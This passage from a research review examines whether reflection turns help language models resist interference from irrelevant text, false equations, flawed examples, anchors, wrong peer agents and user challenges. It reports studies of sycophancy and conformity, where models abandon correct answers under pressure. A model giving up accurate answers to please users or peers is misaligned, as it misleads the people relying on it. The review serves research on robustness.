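| Rewritten prompt only | 80.3% | 0.91 |

The fourth row is the most informative for reflection. The model was given a cleaned version of the question, but leaving the original in the context as well lowered the score by almost six points. A reflection turn always leaves the original in place and doesn't supply a cleaned version. This suggests that reflection would recover less than a rewrite does, though Weston and Sukhbaatar did not test a reflection turn.

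The average also combines very different scores. With the instruction, the model scored only 38% when the user suggested a wrong answer and 92% when the user suggested the right one, so the user's opinion still had much of its influence. Rewriting removed nearly all of that influence, so the model also lost the benefit of correct suggestions.

Rewriting can also fail because the model doing it reads the distracting text too, and may keep that text or delete something the answer needs. Weston and Sukhbaatar also noticed that weaker models sometimes made mistakes when copying long passages. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes a later method that avoids copying. The model specifies in its output which parts of the context it will use next, and the software masks the rest, but the model must still identify the relevant parts correctly.

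A more basic limit is that irrelevance is easier to recognize than falsehood. A model can drop the sentence about Max without knowing how many books he has, but it has to work out that a directly relevant equation is false before dropping it.

### False equations

In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this harder case with 400 mathematics questions. They had GPT-4 write correct equations for each question. A second model then altered a number, an operation or the order of the terms to imitate common human mistakes. The tested model received the question with the false equations, as if a student had submitted a flawed partial solution.

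A model can fail such a question because the equations misled it or because it couldn't have solved the question anyway. To separate the two causes, Feng and colleagues first ran each model once without the equations and kept only the questions it got right. They then ran those questions again, with and without the equations. Even without the equations, scores on this second run were below 100% because the models' answers vary from run to run. Mixtral 8×7B scored only 76.92%, so it missed nearly a quarter of the questions it had answered correctly the first time.

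In a third condition, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) included an instruction to correct any misinformation and a demonstration of how to do it. The recovered shares below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | No false equations | False equations | False equations, told to correct them | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.03% | 85.64% | 88.21% | 0.21 |
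| Llama-3.2-90B | 96.43% | 56.69% | 69.06% | 0.31 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 95.22% | 73.46% | 74.93% | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.43% | 38.30% | 44.11% | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.25% | 38.41% | 38.67% | 0.01 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 88.20% | 55.84% | 54.98% | −0.03 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.92% | 26.38% | 21.39% | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.73% | 40.74% | 26.80% | −0.45 |

The false equations lowered accuracy far more than one irrelevant sentence did in GSM-IC, and the warning recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy at best. The 95% confidence intervals with and without the warning overlap for every model except Llama-3.2-90B, which improved with the warning, and Llama-3.2-1B, which got worse. Mixtral 8×7B scored higher when the system prompt told it to follow all the information in the question (32.64%) than when the prompt told it to correct errors.

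The models' written steps show why the warning worked so poorly. Without it, the responses corrected the false equations in 14.5% of cases. With it, 48.25% of responses contained an accurate correction, 34.75% contained one that missed part of the error or introduced a new one, and 17% contained none. The smallest model was the most extreme case: the warning raised the share of its responses that attempted a correction from 2.25% to 51.5%, but almost all of the new corrections were wrong. As with the requests to "find problems" in clean contexts, the instruction led the model to make more changes without improving its ability to identify what needed changing.

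By contrast, the warning raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of attempted corrections from 9.25% to 94.25% but raised its accuracy by less than three points. The model was already solving most of the questions without commenting on the false equations, presumably by ignoring them and doing its own calculation. Whether a model explicitly corrects the equations is therefore a poor guide to whether they misled it.

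The warning also lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the clean questions, from 98.03% to 96.13%. The 4.5-point difference between its effects in the interfered and clean contexts therefore consists of a 2.6-point gain in the interfered context and a 1.9-point loss in the clean one.

### Where a correction comes in the reasoning

Feng and colleagues then tested whether the timing of a correction matters. Using the three smallest Llama models, they replaced a step in the model's reasoning with an accurate correction of the false equation and let the model continue from there.

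With the correction as the first step, the 11-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 38% to 77%. The recovered share was about 0.78 for this model, 0.65 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.19 for the smallest. Corrections in the first tenth of the reasoning worked best, and later ones helped less. For the smallest model, a correction after the first tenth could leave accuracy lower than no correction at all. This is probably because later steps already depended on the false equation, and a single sentence in the middle did not undo them.

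These corrections came from the researchers, who knew the true equations, so they are a form of external feedback. Even with them, every model scored below its accuracy on clean prompts. A model that had to find the error itself would probably do worse.

Feng and colleagues ran all of these tests within a single pass, without a reflection turn, so applying their results to reflection is an inference. A check made only after the answer comes later than any of the inserted corrections, when the whole solution may rest on the false equation. If corrections keep recovering less the later they come, such a check should recover less than an early correction. But a reflection turn lets the model discard its solution and start again, whereas the inserted sentence required it to continue the existing one. A second attempt that starts with an accurate correction might work as well as an early correction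 in the first. Much depends on whether the model actually starts again or only reviews its old steps.

Based on the finding about timing, the researchers wrote 1,054 responses that correct the false information in the first step, then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (trained it further) on them. Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy with false equations from 85.64% to 95.11%, and adding the warning raised it to 95.68%. The recovered share for the combination is 0.81, about four times that of the warning alone.

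Feng and colleagues describe the combined result as only 0.03% below the accuracy without misinformation. Their baseline is the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which fine-tuning had lowered to 95.71%. The combined result is still more than two points below the original model's 98.03%.

The fine-tuned model attempted a correction on every question with false equations, and about 80% of its attempts were accurate. It may have learned to detect errors, or just to rewrite any equations that come with a question. Telling these apart requires another condition in which the equations are correct. The difference matters to users whose partial solutions are right, because they would not want the model to change them.

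### Flawed worked examples

The worked examples in a prompt can also contain misleading material. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 three worked examples before each question. The examples' questions and final answers were always correct, but in the noisy versions the reasoning between them had extra irrelevant or inaccurate steps.

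One example adds 86 and 57 in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. The last digits add up to 13 in decimal, which in base 9 is 4 with 1 to carry, and the full answer is 154. The inaccurate version inserts 13 + 8 = 21 and 5 + 9 = 14, which are not part of the calculation, and still ends with 154. Irrelevant versions insert true but useless facts, such as the names of the Earth's oceans. The other tasks are base-11 addition, turning commands such as "turn around right" into sequences of actions, and working out family relations.

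Zhou and colleagues ran one of the few studies of interference in the prompt that includes all four conditions for a fair test of reflection. They applied Huang and colleagues' intrinsic self-correction procedure with both clean and noisy examples. Each cell below gives the accuracy of a single answer and then the accuracy after self-correction. The noisy columns average over three noise levels.

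| Task | Clean examples | Irrelevant steps | Inaccurate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 46.4% → 24.3% | 32.1% → 15.0% | 13.1% → 14.8% |
| Base-11 addition | 23.9% → 11.2% | 14.5% → 7.4% | 8.1% → 5.5% |
| Commands, same length as the examples | 32.7% → 23.9% | 25.4% → 17.3% | 26.0% → 18.5% |
| Commands, longer than the examples | 9.2% → 4.9% | 6.5% → 3.7% | 6.6% → 3.7% |
| Family relations | 45.7% → 21.8% | 42.7% → 22.7% | 32.8% → 24.6% |

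Self-correction lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was base-9 addition with inaccurate steps, where it raised accuracy by 1.7 points. In this case, self-correction lowered accuracy from 23.2% to 18.4% at the lowest noise level but raised it from 6.0% to 12.3% at the highest.

The number of answers that were already correct before the reflection turn explains most of this, without assuming that self-correction resists bad examples. Zhou and colleagues also ran the procedure with oracle stopping, which isolates the repairs. Those results imply that it repaired about 13% of wrong base-9 answers, whether the examples were clean or contained irrelevant or inaccurate steps. Intrinsic self-correction may not repair errors at exactly this rate, but there is no sign that bad examples made repair easier. They did leave fewer correct answers at risk. With clean examples, repairs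 could add about 7 points, while 46 points' worth of correct answers could go wrong. With inaccurate steps, repairs could add almost 12 points, and only 13 were at risk.

A large difference between the two gains, (I₁ − I₀) − (C₁ − C₀), is good evidence of protection only if accuracy in the interfered context also rises substantially. For base-9 addition with inaccurate steps, the difference is 1.7 + 22.1, or 23.8 points, but the recovered share is only 0.05. Almost all of the difference arises because self-correction lowered accuracy in the clean context by 22.1 points.

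The experiment was unfavourable to reflection in some respects. It used a 2023 model at temperature 1, where answers change easily. The model also knew little about these tasks beyond what the examples taught it, and solved only 7.2% of the base-9 questions without any examples. When it rechecked an answer, it had to rely on the same faulty examples it had learned from. A model that already understood base-9 addition could also use that knowledge to check its answers.

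### Voting and rewriting with flawed examples

Majority voting did better than self-correction throughout, but gave much less protection than in GSM-IC. In base-9 addition, voting raised accuracy from 46.4% to 61.5% with clean examples and from 13.1% to 18.5% with inaccurate ones. Much of the gain with clean examples came from removing randomness, since a single answer at temperature zero scored 61.0%. Inaccurate examples seem to have made the model repeat the same kinds of mistake, whereas the irrelevant sentence in GSM-IC left the correct method available and caused mistakes that varied between attempts.

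Rephrasing the prompt before answering had mixed results. One method raised accuracy on family relations from 32.8% to 47.6% when the prompt's examples contained inaccurate steps. It lowered accuracy on base-9 addition from 32.1% to 24.3% when the examples contained irrelevant steps. The model seems to have had trouble telling which steps to remove because it had no reliable example to compare them with.

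The method that Zhou and colleagues propose supplies that comparison. It requires one worked example that is known to be clean, and it has four steps:

1. The model sees the clean example beside a noisy one. The prompt states that the noisy example has a "distracted explanation and correct answer" and asks the model to write a correct explanation, following the clean example. The model does this several times for each noisy example.
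2. A program discards any rewritten example whose final answer no longer matches the known one, and selects at random from the rest.
3. The model answers the test question several times, with different sets of rewritten examples and the clean one in its context.
4. A majority vote decides the final answer.

This method raised accuracy from 13.1% to 53.7% in base-9 addition with inaccurate steps, and by an average of 17.8 points over all the noisy conditions. But it combines an extra clean example, rewriting and voting. Adding only the clean example to the noisy ones raised accuracy to 33.2%, about half of the improvement. Voting also affects the comparison, so the fairer baselines are votes taken on clean examples (61.5%) and on noisy ones (18.5%). Against these, the method recovers about 82% of the accuracy lost to noise, although some of that still comes from the extra example.

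The check in the second step takes little work because the prompt already contains the answers to the worked examples. The test question can't be checked this way because its answer isn't supplied. It is therefore easier to correct the examples before the model answers than to correct its answer afterwards. An ordinary reflection turn would not include the clean example or the statement that the others are flawed.

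### Numbers that influence an estimate

People who have just heard a number tend to give estimates close to it, even when it is irrelevant. Psychologists call the number an anchor. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same effect in language models and tests whether a further turn reduces it.

Their 100 questions present anchors in two ways. In 60, the model first answers whether a quantity is higher or lower than some value, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimates the quantity. In the other 40, an unrelated number comes just before the question, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about the weight of a pelican. The system prompt calls for short answers, so models without built-in reasoning estimate without writing out steps.

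For the higher-or-lower questions, the researchers ran each model 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and computed

anchor index = |median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

If anchors of 2,000 and 3,000 fjords produce median estimates of 2,200 and 2,700, the index is 0.5, because the estimates differ by half as much as the anchors. A question counted as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For the unrelated numbers, a question counted as anchored if the estimate differed significantly from the one made without the number, and by more than 20% on average. By these criteria, 22% to 61% of questions were anchored, depending on the model.

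The plain reflection turn was "Please rethink the above answer and give a more accurate answer." A much more specific prompt, which the researchers call Anti-DP, told the model to identify independent criteria before accepting any reference value, to consider how it would judge the question without one, and then to rethink the answer. The model had up to 128 tokens for this reasoning before a final request for a more accurate answer.

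| Share of questions anchored | No further turn | Plain rethink | Own criteria first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, higher-or-lower questions | 38.3% | 36.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unrelated numbers | 29.0% | 41.0% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all questions | 34.7% | 38.4% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, higher-or-lower questions | 43.3% | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unrelated numbers | 35.0% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
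| Qwen2.5-7B, all questions | 40.0% | 48.0% | 40.8% |

The plain rethink prompt raised the overall share of anchored questions for both models. The increase for Llama was only about four questions in 100, which is weak evidence of harm, but neither model's result suggests a benefit. The more specific prompt reduced anchoring on the higher-or-lower questions for both models, by half for Llama. This is some of the better evidence that a further turn can counteract interference that came before the first answer.

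The same prompt increased the share of anchored questions when the numbers were unrelated. One possible reason is that the warning about a "reference value", which fits the fjord question because it contains one, may draw attention to a slot machine that the model might otherwise have ignored. Another is that estimates may vary more after extra reasoning. The measure for unrelated numbers is the average size of the difference between two answers, so more random variation would raise it even if the anchor's influence had not grown.

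None of these figures measures accuracy. The high and low anchors lay between half and twice the true value, and the researchers chose questions whose answers the models were unlikely to know. An anchor could therefore bring an uninformed guess closer to the truth, and removing the anchor's influence could make the estimate less accurate. The experiment would have to report the error of the estimates before and after rethinking to show whether rethinking improves them.

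*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar failure with stronger models. When the anchor was an expert's opinion, reflection, written reasoning and an instruction to ignore the anchor all failed to reduce the bias of GPT-4 and GPT-4o effectively. Giving the model anchors on both sides was more promising. On one question, GPT-4's average estimate was 10.00 without an anchor. With written reasoning it was 13.52 after one anchor and 8.73 after the other, and when the prompt contained both anchors it was 10.07. The two anchors roughly cancelled out, but a user can choose an opposing anchor only if they know which way the first one is likely to mislead.

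## Wrong answers from other agents

Unlike false equations and flawed examples, other agents' answers often reach a model after it has given its first answer. In a multi-agent system, several models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, read each other's answers and answer again. A model that was right the first time only has to keep its answer. But the other agents may be right when it is wrong, so a recheck is useful only if it helps the model distinguish these two cases.

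### Six simulated peers

Qu and colleagues compared a reflection turn with written reasoning in this setting. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, which cover logic puzzles, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. Each trial had two or three rounds:

1. The model answers the question alone.
2. The model sees one-line answers from six named peers, such as "I am leaning toward (D)", and answers again. A program writes these lines from templates. The model's first answer stays in its context.
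3. In the reflection condition, a further message asks the model to consider whether the peers should influence its decision and whether the question supports its current answer. The model may keep or change that answer.

The six peers all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split. In the split condition, which served as the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. The table shows the results after the second round, before any reflection.

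| Model | Harmful revision, split peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, split peers | Beneficial revision, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer raised the harmful revision rate by 47.3 points, while peers who unanimously gave the right answer raised the beneficial rate by only 18.8. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, and they suggest two reasons. The peers gave answers without arguments, which may be enough to make a model doubt a right answer but not enough to help it solve a question it got wrong. The questions a model first gets wrong are also likely to be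 harder.

The data do show this difference, but the choice of baseline exaggerates it. The split peers used as the baseline already favoured the right answer by three votes to one for each wrong option, so unanimous right peers could add less. Comparing the two unanimous conditions gives a much smaller gap, 62.9% against 51.5%. The models also differ a lot. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, right or wrong, while right peers raised Mistral-7B's beneficial rate more than wrong peers raised its harmful rate.

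Another result counts against both explanations. When the models' first answers were wrong, unanimous wrong peers moved 56.8% of them to the peers' own option, slightly more than unanimous right peers corrected. If difficulty or missing arguments limited the peers' influence on these questions, the wrong peers should have had less influence too.

Some of the changes were to answers that no peer had chosen, which is not conformity. When all six peers were right, Gemma-2-9B changed 30.6% of its answers but corrected only 5.0% of its wrong ones, so at least a quarter of all its answers must have changed in this way. For Mistral-7B, the share was at least 30%. When all six peers said they were unsure, Mistral-7B still changed 44.3% of its answers. It may make many of these changes simply because it is asked again. Gemma-2-9B changed only 9.1% in that condition, so being asked again can't account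 for most of its changes.

### Written steps against a reflection turn

Qu and colleagues tested two defences. In one, the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer but had no reflection turn after responding to the peers. In the other, it answered without written reasoning and then had the reflection turn. The rates without a defence differ slightly from those above, apparently because they include trials in which one peer had an authority label. The last row shows what would result from always ignoring the peers and keeping the first answer; it is not an experimental condition.

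| | Wrong peers: harmful revision | Right peers: beneficial revision |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| Written steps | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| Reflection turn | 41.2% | 33.4% |
| Always keep the first answer | 0% | 0% |

On questions that the models first got right, the recovered share was 0.43 for written steps and 0.36 for the reflection turn. With either defence, the models also missed more than a third of the corrections that peers with right answers would have produced. Written steps did slightly better overall and took one fewer call, although the responses were longer.

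The comparison is somewhat unfair to reflection, because the required format allowed only an answer and a confidence score, leaving the model no room to work through the question again. A reflection turn with written steps might do better, but Qu and colleagues did not test one. In the other defence, the written steps also changed the model's first answers, so the two defences started from different sets of right and wrong answers.

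### Returning to the first answer

The third-round answers show that the reflection turn reduced both rates by returning models to their first answers in some trials. In trials without authority labels, it reversed 47.9% of the harmful changes that the models had made after seeing the peers' answers, and 29.8% of the beneficial ones. It was therefore slightly selective, but Qu and colleagues describe it as closer to a partial reset than to a check of which answer is correct.

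The reflection turn also introduced some new errors. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the turn reversed 41.1% of the harmful changes. That alone would have lowered the harmful revision rate by about 26 points, but the rate fell by only 22.7. The difference suggests that a few models kept the right answer despite the wrong peers, then gave it up when asked to reflect.

When all the peers gave the right answer, written steps also raised the share of initially wrong answers that stayed exactly the same, from 27.4% to 50.3%. Qu and colleagues suggest that the model repeated its answer because its first explanation was still in its context. An explanation helps the model keep its answer when peers disagree, whether that answer is right or wrong.

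### When the trade pays

Whether a reflection turn is worth having depends on how often the peers are wrong. Qu and colleagues do not calculate this, but their rates allow a rough estimate. Let *m* be the share of cases in which the peers unanimously give a wrong answer, and suppose they unanimously give the right one in the rest. As before, *a* is the model's initial accuracy. Reflection saves 22.7 of every 100 right answers that face wrong peers and loses 19.3 of every 100 corrections that right peers could have made. It raises accuracy when

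*m* × *a* × 22.7 > (1 − *m*) × (1 − *a*) × 19.3

The table gives the value of *m* above which each defence beats simply taking the answer the model gives after seeing the peers.

| Break-even share of cases with wrong peers | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.7 | *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection turn | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Written steps | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Always keep the first answer | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

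The threshold falls as *a* rises, because a more accurate model has more right answers that its peers could overturn and fewer errors that they could correct. In a clean context, by contrast, high initial accuracy makes a reflection turn more likely to do harm, because the recheck itself can overturn right answers. Here the peers are the source of that risk, and the recheck partly undoes their influence.

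The third row is almost the same as the first because reflection removes about the same proportion of harmful and beneficial changes (36% and 37%), so it works much like a rule that keeps the first answer in roughly a third of the cases. Of 1,000 questions with *a* = 0.7 and *m* = 0.4, the model is right and faces wrong peers on 280, and is wrong and faces right peers on 180. Reflection saves about 64 correct answers and loses about 35 corrections, a net gain of 29. Keeping every first answer saves 179 and loses 95, a net gain of 84, without any further call to the model.

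On these figures, reflection is not the best of the three options for any mix of cases. At an initial accuracy of 0.5, it beats the answer given after seeing the peers only if *m* is above 0.46, but it beats the first answer only if *m* is below 0.45. The gap is too small to show that reflection is always worse, but a large range in which it was best would have shown up. Written steps beat both simple rules, but only when *m* is between 0.42 and 0.47.

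The estimate leaves out two groups whose revision rates the study did not report: initially right answers that face right peers, and initially wrong answers that face wrong peers. Neither group is negligible, since reflection reversed 62.2% of the harmful changes with right peers and 33.4% of the beneficial changes with wrong ones. The calculation also assumes that the peers are wrong equally often whether or not the model is. Copies of the same model tend to fail on the same questions, so a system built from them would have fewer cases where the model is right and its peers are wrong, or the reverse, and someone would have to count each kind separately.

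### Authority and group labels

In half of the trials, Qu and colleagues gave one peer a title such as "team leader" or "research director". When the peers were split, the title raised the harmful revision rate from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered the beneficial rate from 32.7% to 30.4%. When the peers were unanimous, it raised either rate by no more than 2.5 points.

A second experiment found a much larger effect, but the result reflects both the titles and the number of peers who gave each answer. As the number of peers with titles rose from one to five, the models changed to those peers' answer about 30 points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. The peers without titles always gave the opposite answer, so each added title also moved a vote from one side to the other. The smaller figures from the first experiment are a better guide to the effect of a title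 by itself.

Other studies also found that labels matter. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports a hierarchy of influence across four levels of claimed expertise on scientific, legal and medical questions. *Belief in Authority* (2026) calls inserting a title into a single prompt unrealistic and instead uses 12-turn conversations between agents.

A meaningless group label can change how often models adopt a wrong answer from their peers. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without labels, the models adopted it in 13.3% of trials. The rate rose to 16.4% when the prompt put the model and its peers in "Group Blue", and fell to 4.2% when the peers were in "Group Green" instead. Having the models write out their steps halved the rate without labels to 6.7% and reduced the difference between the two colours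 to about three percentage points. This supports the finding that reasoning protects against wrong peers, but the unanimous peers were never right, so the experiment could not show whether reasoning also makes models reject correct answers from peers.

### Larger models

The four models that Qu and colleagues tested are small, and a stronger model might be better at telling right peers from wrong ones. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Four scripted peers gave either the right answer or the same wrong one. The questions came from GPQA, MMLU (a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects) and SimpleQA (which asks for short facts without offering options).

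When the other agents all gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it on 22.8% of the MMLU questions they had answered correctly alone, 54.8% of those in GPQA and 71.0% of those in SimpleQA. Larger models were no more resistant within this range of sizes. Accuracy predicted resistance better than size did, especially across MMLU subjects, where the models switched less often in subjects on which they scored higher.

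The reflection defence was an instruction to "reconsider the question carefully on its own merits", added in the same turn as the peers' answers, and the model had to answer immediately. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with no instruction.

| | Right answers kept against wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by right peers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| GPQA | +8.3 | −16.0 |
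| SimpleQA | +10.0 | −8.0 |

From these results, the break-even share of wrong peers on MMLU is 0.66 at an initial accuracy of 0.5, 0.45 at 0.7 and 0.18 at 0.9, all well above the values for the smaller models. On SimpleQA, where the models answered only 9.4% of questions correctly on their own, the instruction would help only if the peers were wrong almost 90% of the time. However, on MMLU at an initial accuracy of 0.7, the instruction beats both simple rules when *m* is between about 0.45 and 0.52, because these models kept right answers more often than the smaller ones did while still accepting some corrections.

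The prompts did not include the model's own earlier answer, yet the instruction moved answers back towards it, so copying from the context can't be the whole reason reflection restores first answers. Asking the model to consider the question on its merits seems to make it give less weight to everything the peers said, right or wrong. Hussain and Nielbo tried to avoid this with a prompt that told the model to change its answer only if it could identify a specific reason why the peers were right. On MMLU, that prompt also prevented more corrections (10.7 points) than switches from right answers to wrong ones (4.9 points).

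In the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can usually work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, step-by-step reasoning raised the share of right answers kept from 70.7% to 77.9% and the share of wrong answers corrected from 62.9% to 72.5%. It made no clear difference in the 37 subjects that depend mainly on recall. Hussain and Nielbo chose this division after seeing part of the pattern, so it needs a test on new data. The result may differ from that for the smaller models because the larger ones reasoned without an earlier explanation of their own in the context and could complete the derivation more often.

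The newest models still respond to peers, at least when the alternatives are plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to choose a word for a blank in a sentence. When ten simulated participants all preferred a word that the model itself sometimes used, the model chose that word more often, by 49 percentage points on average. When they preferred a word with a very different meaning, the model's choices did not change. Several words can fit such a sentence, so following the group was often harmless. The experiment shows that peers can influence a model's choice between plausible words, but it provides little evidence about whether they can make these models abandon a right answer. It also did not include a reflection turn.

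### Real peers

A reflection turn after scripted peers differs from one in a live discussion, where other models make their own mistakes and give reasons. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, made the scripted case more realistic by adding a history of earlier rounds, so that a model could see how often each peer had agreed with it. They then tested a separate reflection turn on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The turn reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the peers by 6% for Qwen2.5-7B, but increased it by up to 20% for the Llama models. A prompt that described the model as confident and independent gave higher average accuracy with peers than the reflection turn did (52.4% against 48.2%).

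Song and colleagues also found that models lost more right answers than they gained. But each peer gave the right answer only about a third of the time, so the models had many more chances to go wrong than to improve.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five live copies of GPT-4o 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When the copies disagreed on a question, each answered it again under three conditions: without seeing its peers' responses, with their answers, and with their answers and reasoning. The first condition is a recheck without peers, which the scripted experiment of Qu and colleagues lacks.

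The copies changed 37.0% of their answers when they rechecked without seeing peers' answers and 46.9% when they saw them, so counting every change in the second condition as conformity would greatly overstate the peers' influence. Hao and colleagues looked separately at answers that had survived the recheck without peers. Among cases with the same level of peer support for the model's own answer, 33.1% of wrong answers changed to a right one that a peer had given, and about 24.4% of right answers changed to a wrong one. This is the opposite of the asymmetry that Qu and colleagues found. The comparison leaves out almost half of the wrong answers that had survived the recheck, because no peer had given the right answer.

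| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | Accuracy on disagreements | Majority vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering without peers | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

Agents that reconsidered their answers without peers reached the same majority-vote accuracy as agents in the full exchange of reasoning, which used 57% more tokens. The published counts imply that rechecking without peers made 23.6% of the right answers wrong and corrected 22.2% of the wrong ones. It still raised accuracy on the questions where agents disagreed, because only 37% of the first answers to those questions were right. Hao and colleagues did not test whether using the extra tokens to generate more first answers, and then taking a vote, would have done as well.

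A wrong peer can be more persuasive when it gives reasons. A separate test used questions chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted a single peer's wrong answer in 64.4% of trials when the peer gave no argument and in 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false one. The rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus were lower but also rose when the peer gave an argument. Results from the scripted peers without arguments may therefore understate the danger, though real peers can also give good reasons for right answers.

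Other studies of live debate found that its value depends on how many agents are wrong. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), debate was never significantly better than majority voting when one agent had false information, because that agent could persuade others during debate but not in a vote. When most agents were misinformed, a vote usually failed and debate did better. *SLMJury* (2026) studied small models that judge whether answers are correct. When its agents disagreed, wrong arguments swayed the correct agent in 35% to 40% of cases, which the paper attributes to a critique step that made the agent doubt its verdict.

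Hao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage with a prompt that encouraged independence. They first tested it on correct answers that the model had kept when rechecking without peers but that were at high risk of changing. The prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points, but choosing those cases required knowing the correct answers. When they chose cases using only information that a real system would have, the prompt reduced harmful changes by 1.4 points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. That information could be used to predict which answers were likely to change, but not which changes would be mistakes.

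## Challenges and false claims in later turns

Peers influence a model by proposing another answer, but a user can influence it just by expressing doubt. "Are you sure?" is a request to recheck, but it also suggests that the answer is wrong, because people seldom ask it about an answer they accept. A reflection turn that begins with this question therefore introduces interference itself. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

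A model can be right to change its answer after a challenge. Suppose it answers correctly 80% of the time, and users challenge 60% of its wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones. Of 1,000 answers, they challenge 120 wrong ones and 40 right ones, so 75% of the challenged answers are wrong. In the experiments below, a program challenges either right and wrong answers alike or only right ones. A challenge is then no evidence of an error, but the model isn't told this.

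### The FlipFlop experiment

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, introduced this kind of test as the FlipFlop experiment. They tested ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on seven tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, such as judging whether a summary is consistent with its source. After the model answered, a program sent one of five challenges. If the model's response to the challenge was unclear, the program sent a third message to get a final answer. The models ran at temperature zero, so random sampling explains few of the changes in answers.

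| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Accuracy change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
| Disagreement from a user who claims a PhD | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
| User's teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

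In the paper's headline figures, models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 points of accuracy. The averages from its breakdown by wording are slightly lower, at about 42% and 16 points. Every model lost accuracy, from 1.3 points for Cohere's Command-XL to 35.1 for Claude 1.3.

Adding "I don't think so" to "Are you sure?" more than doubled the share of right answers that models changed. The same disagreement did more damage without a claim to a PhD than with one, although Laban and colleagues count the PhD result as evidence that authority persuades models. The experiment had no neutral request to recheck, so it can't show how much of the 8.1-point loss after "Are you sure?" came from the hint of an error and how much from being asked again.

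The models changed wrong answers somewhat more often than right ones. But a wrong answer can change to another wrong one, so the third column overstates the beneficial revision rate. The other published figures allow a rough estimate of that rate for GPT-4. It first answered 88.4% of questions correctly and changed 10.4% of those answers, which alone would have lowered its accuracy by about 9.2 points. Its accuracy fell by only 6.4 points, so it must have corrected roughly a quarter of its wrong answers. *b*/*h* is therefore about 2.3, well below the 7.6 needed to keep accuracy from falling when it starts at 88.4%.

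Some changes may reflect a preference for one label rather than reconsideration of the question. On the summary task, about 95% of GPT-4's changes were from "inconsistent" to "consistent", while eight of the other models changed more often in the opposite direction. This imbalance also depends on how often each model initially gave each label, so it suggests a preference but doesn't establish one.

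Laban and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on invented conversations in which the model should keep its answer half the time and correct it the other half. Training on a single task increased the loss from 9.5 points to 17.3 or more. Training on three tasks with 40 different challenges, mixed with ordinary instruction data, reduced it to 3.8. On the hardest tasks and challenges, which the training data excluded, the loss was still 12.9 points, down from 26.5 before training. As the researchers point out, a model that never changed its answer would have no loss, so a smaller loss can come from better judgement or just from changing answers less often.

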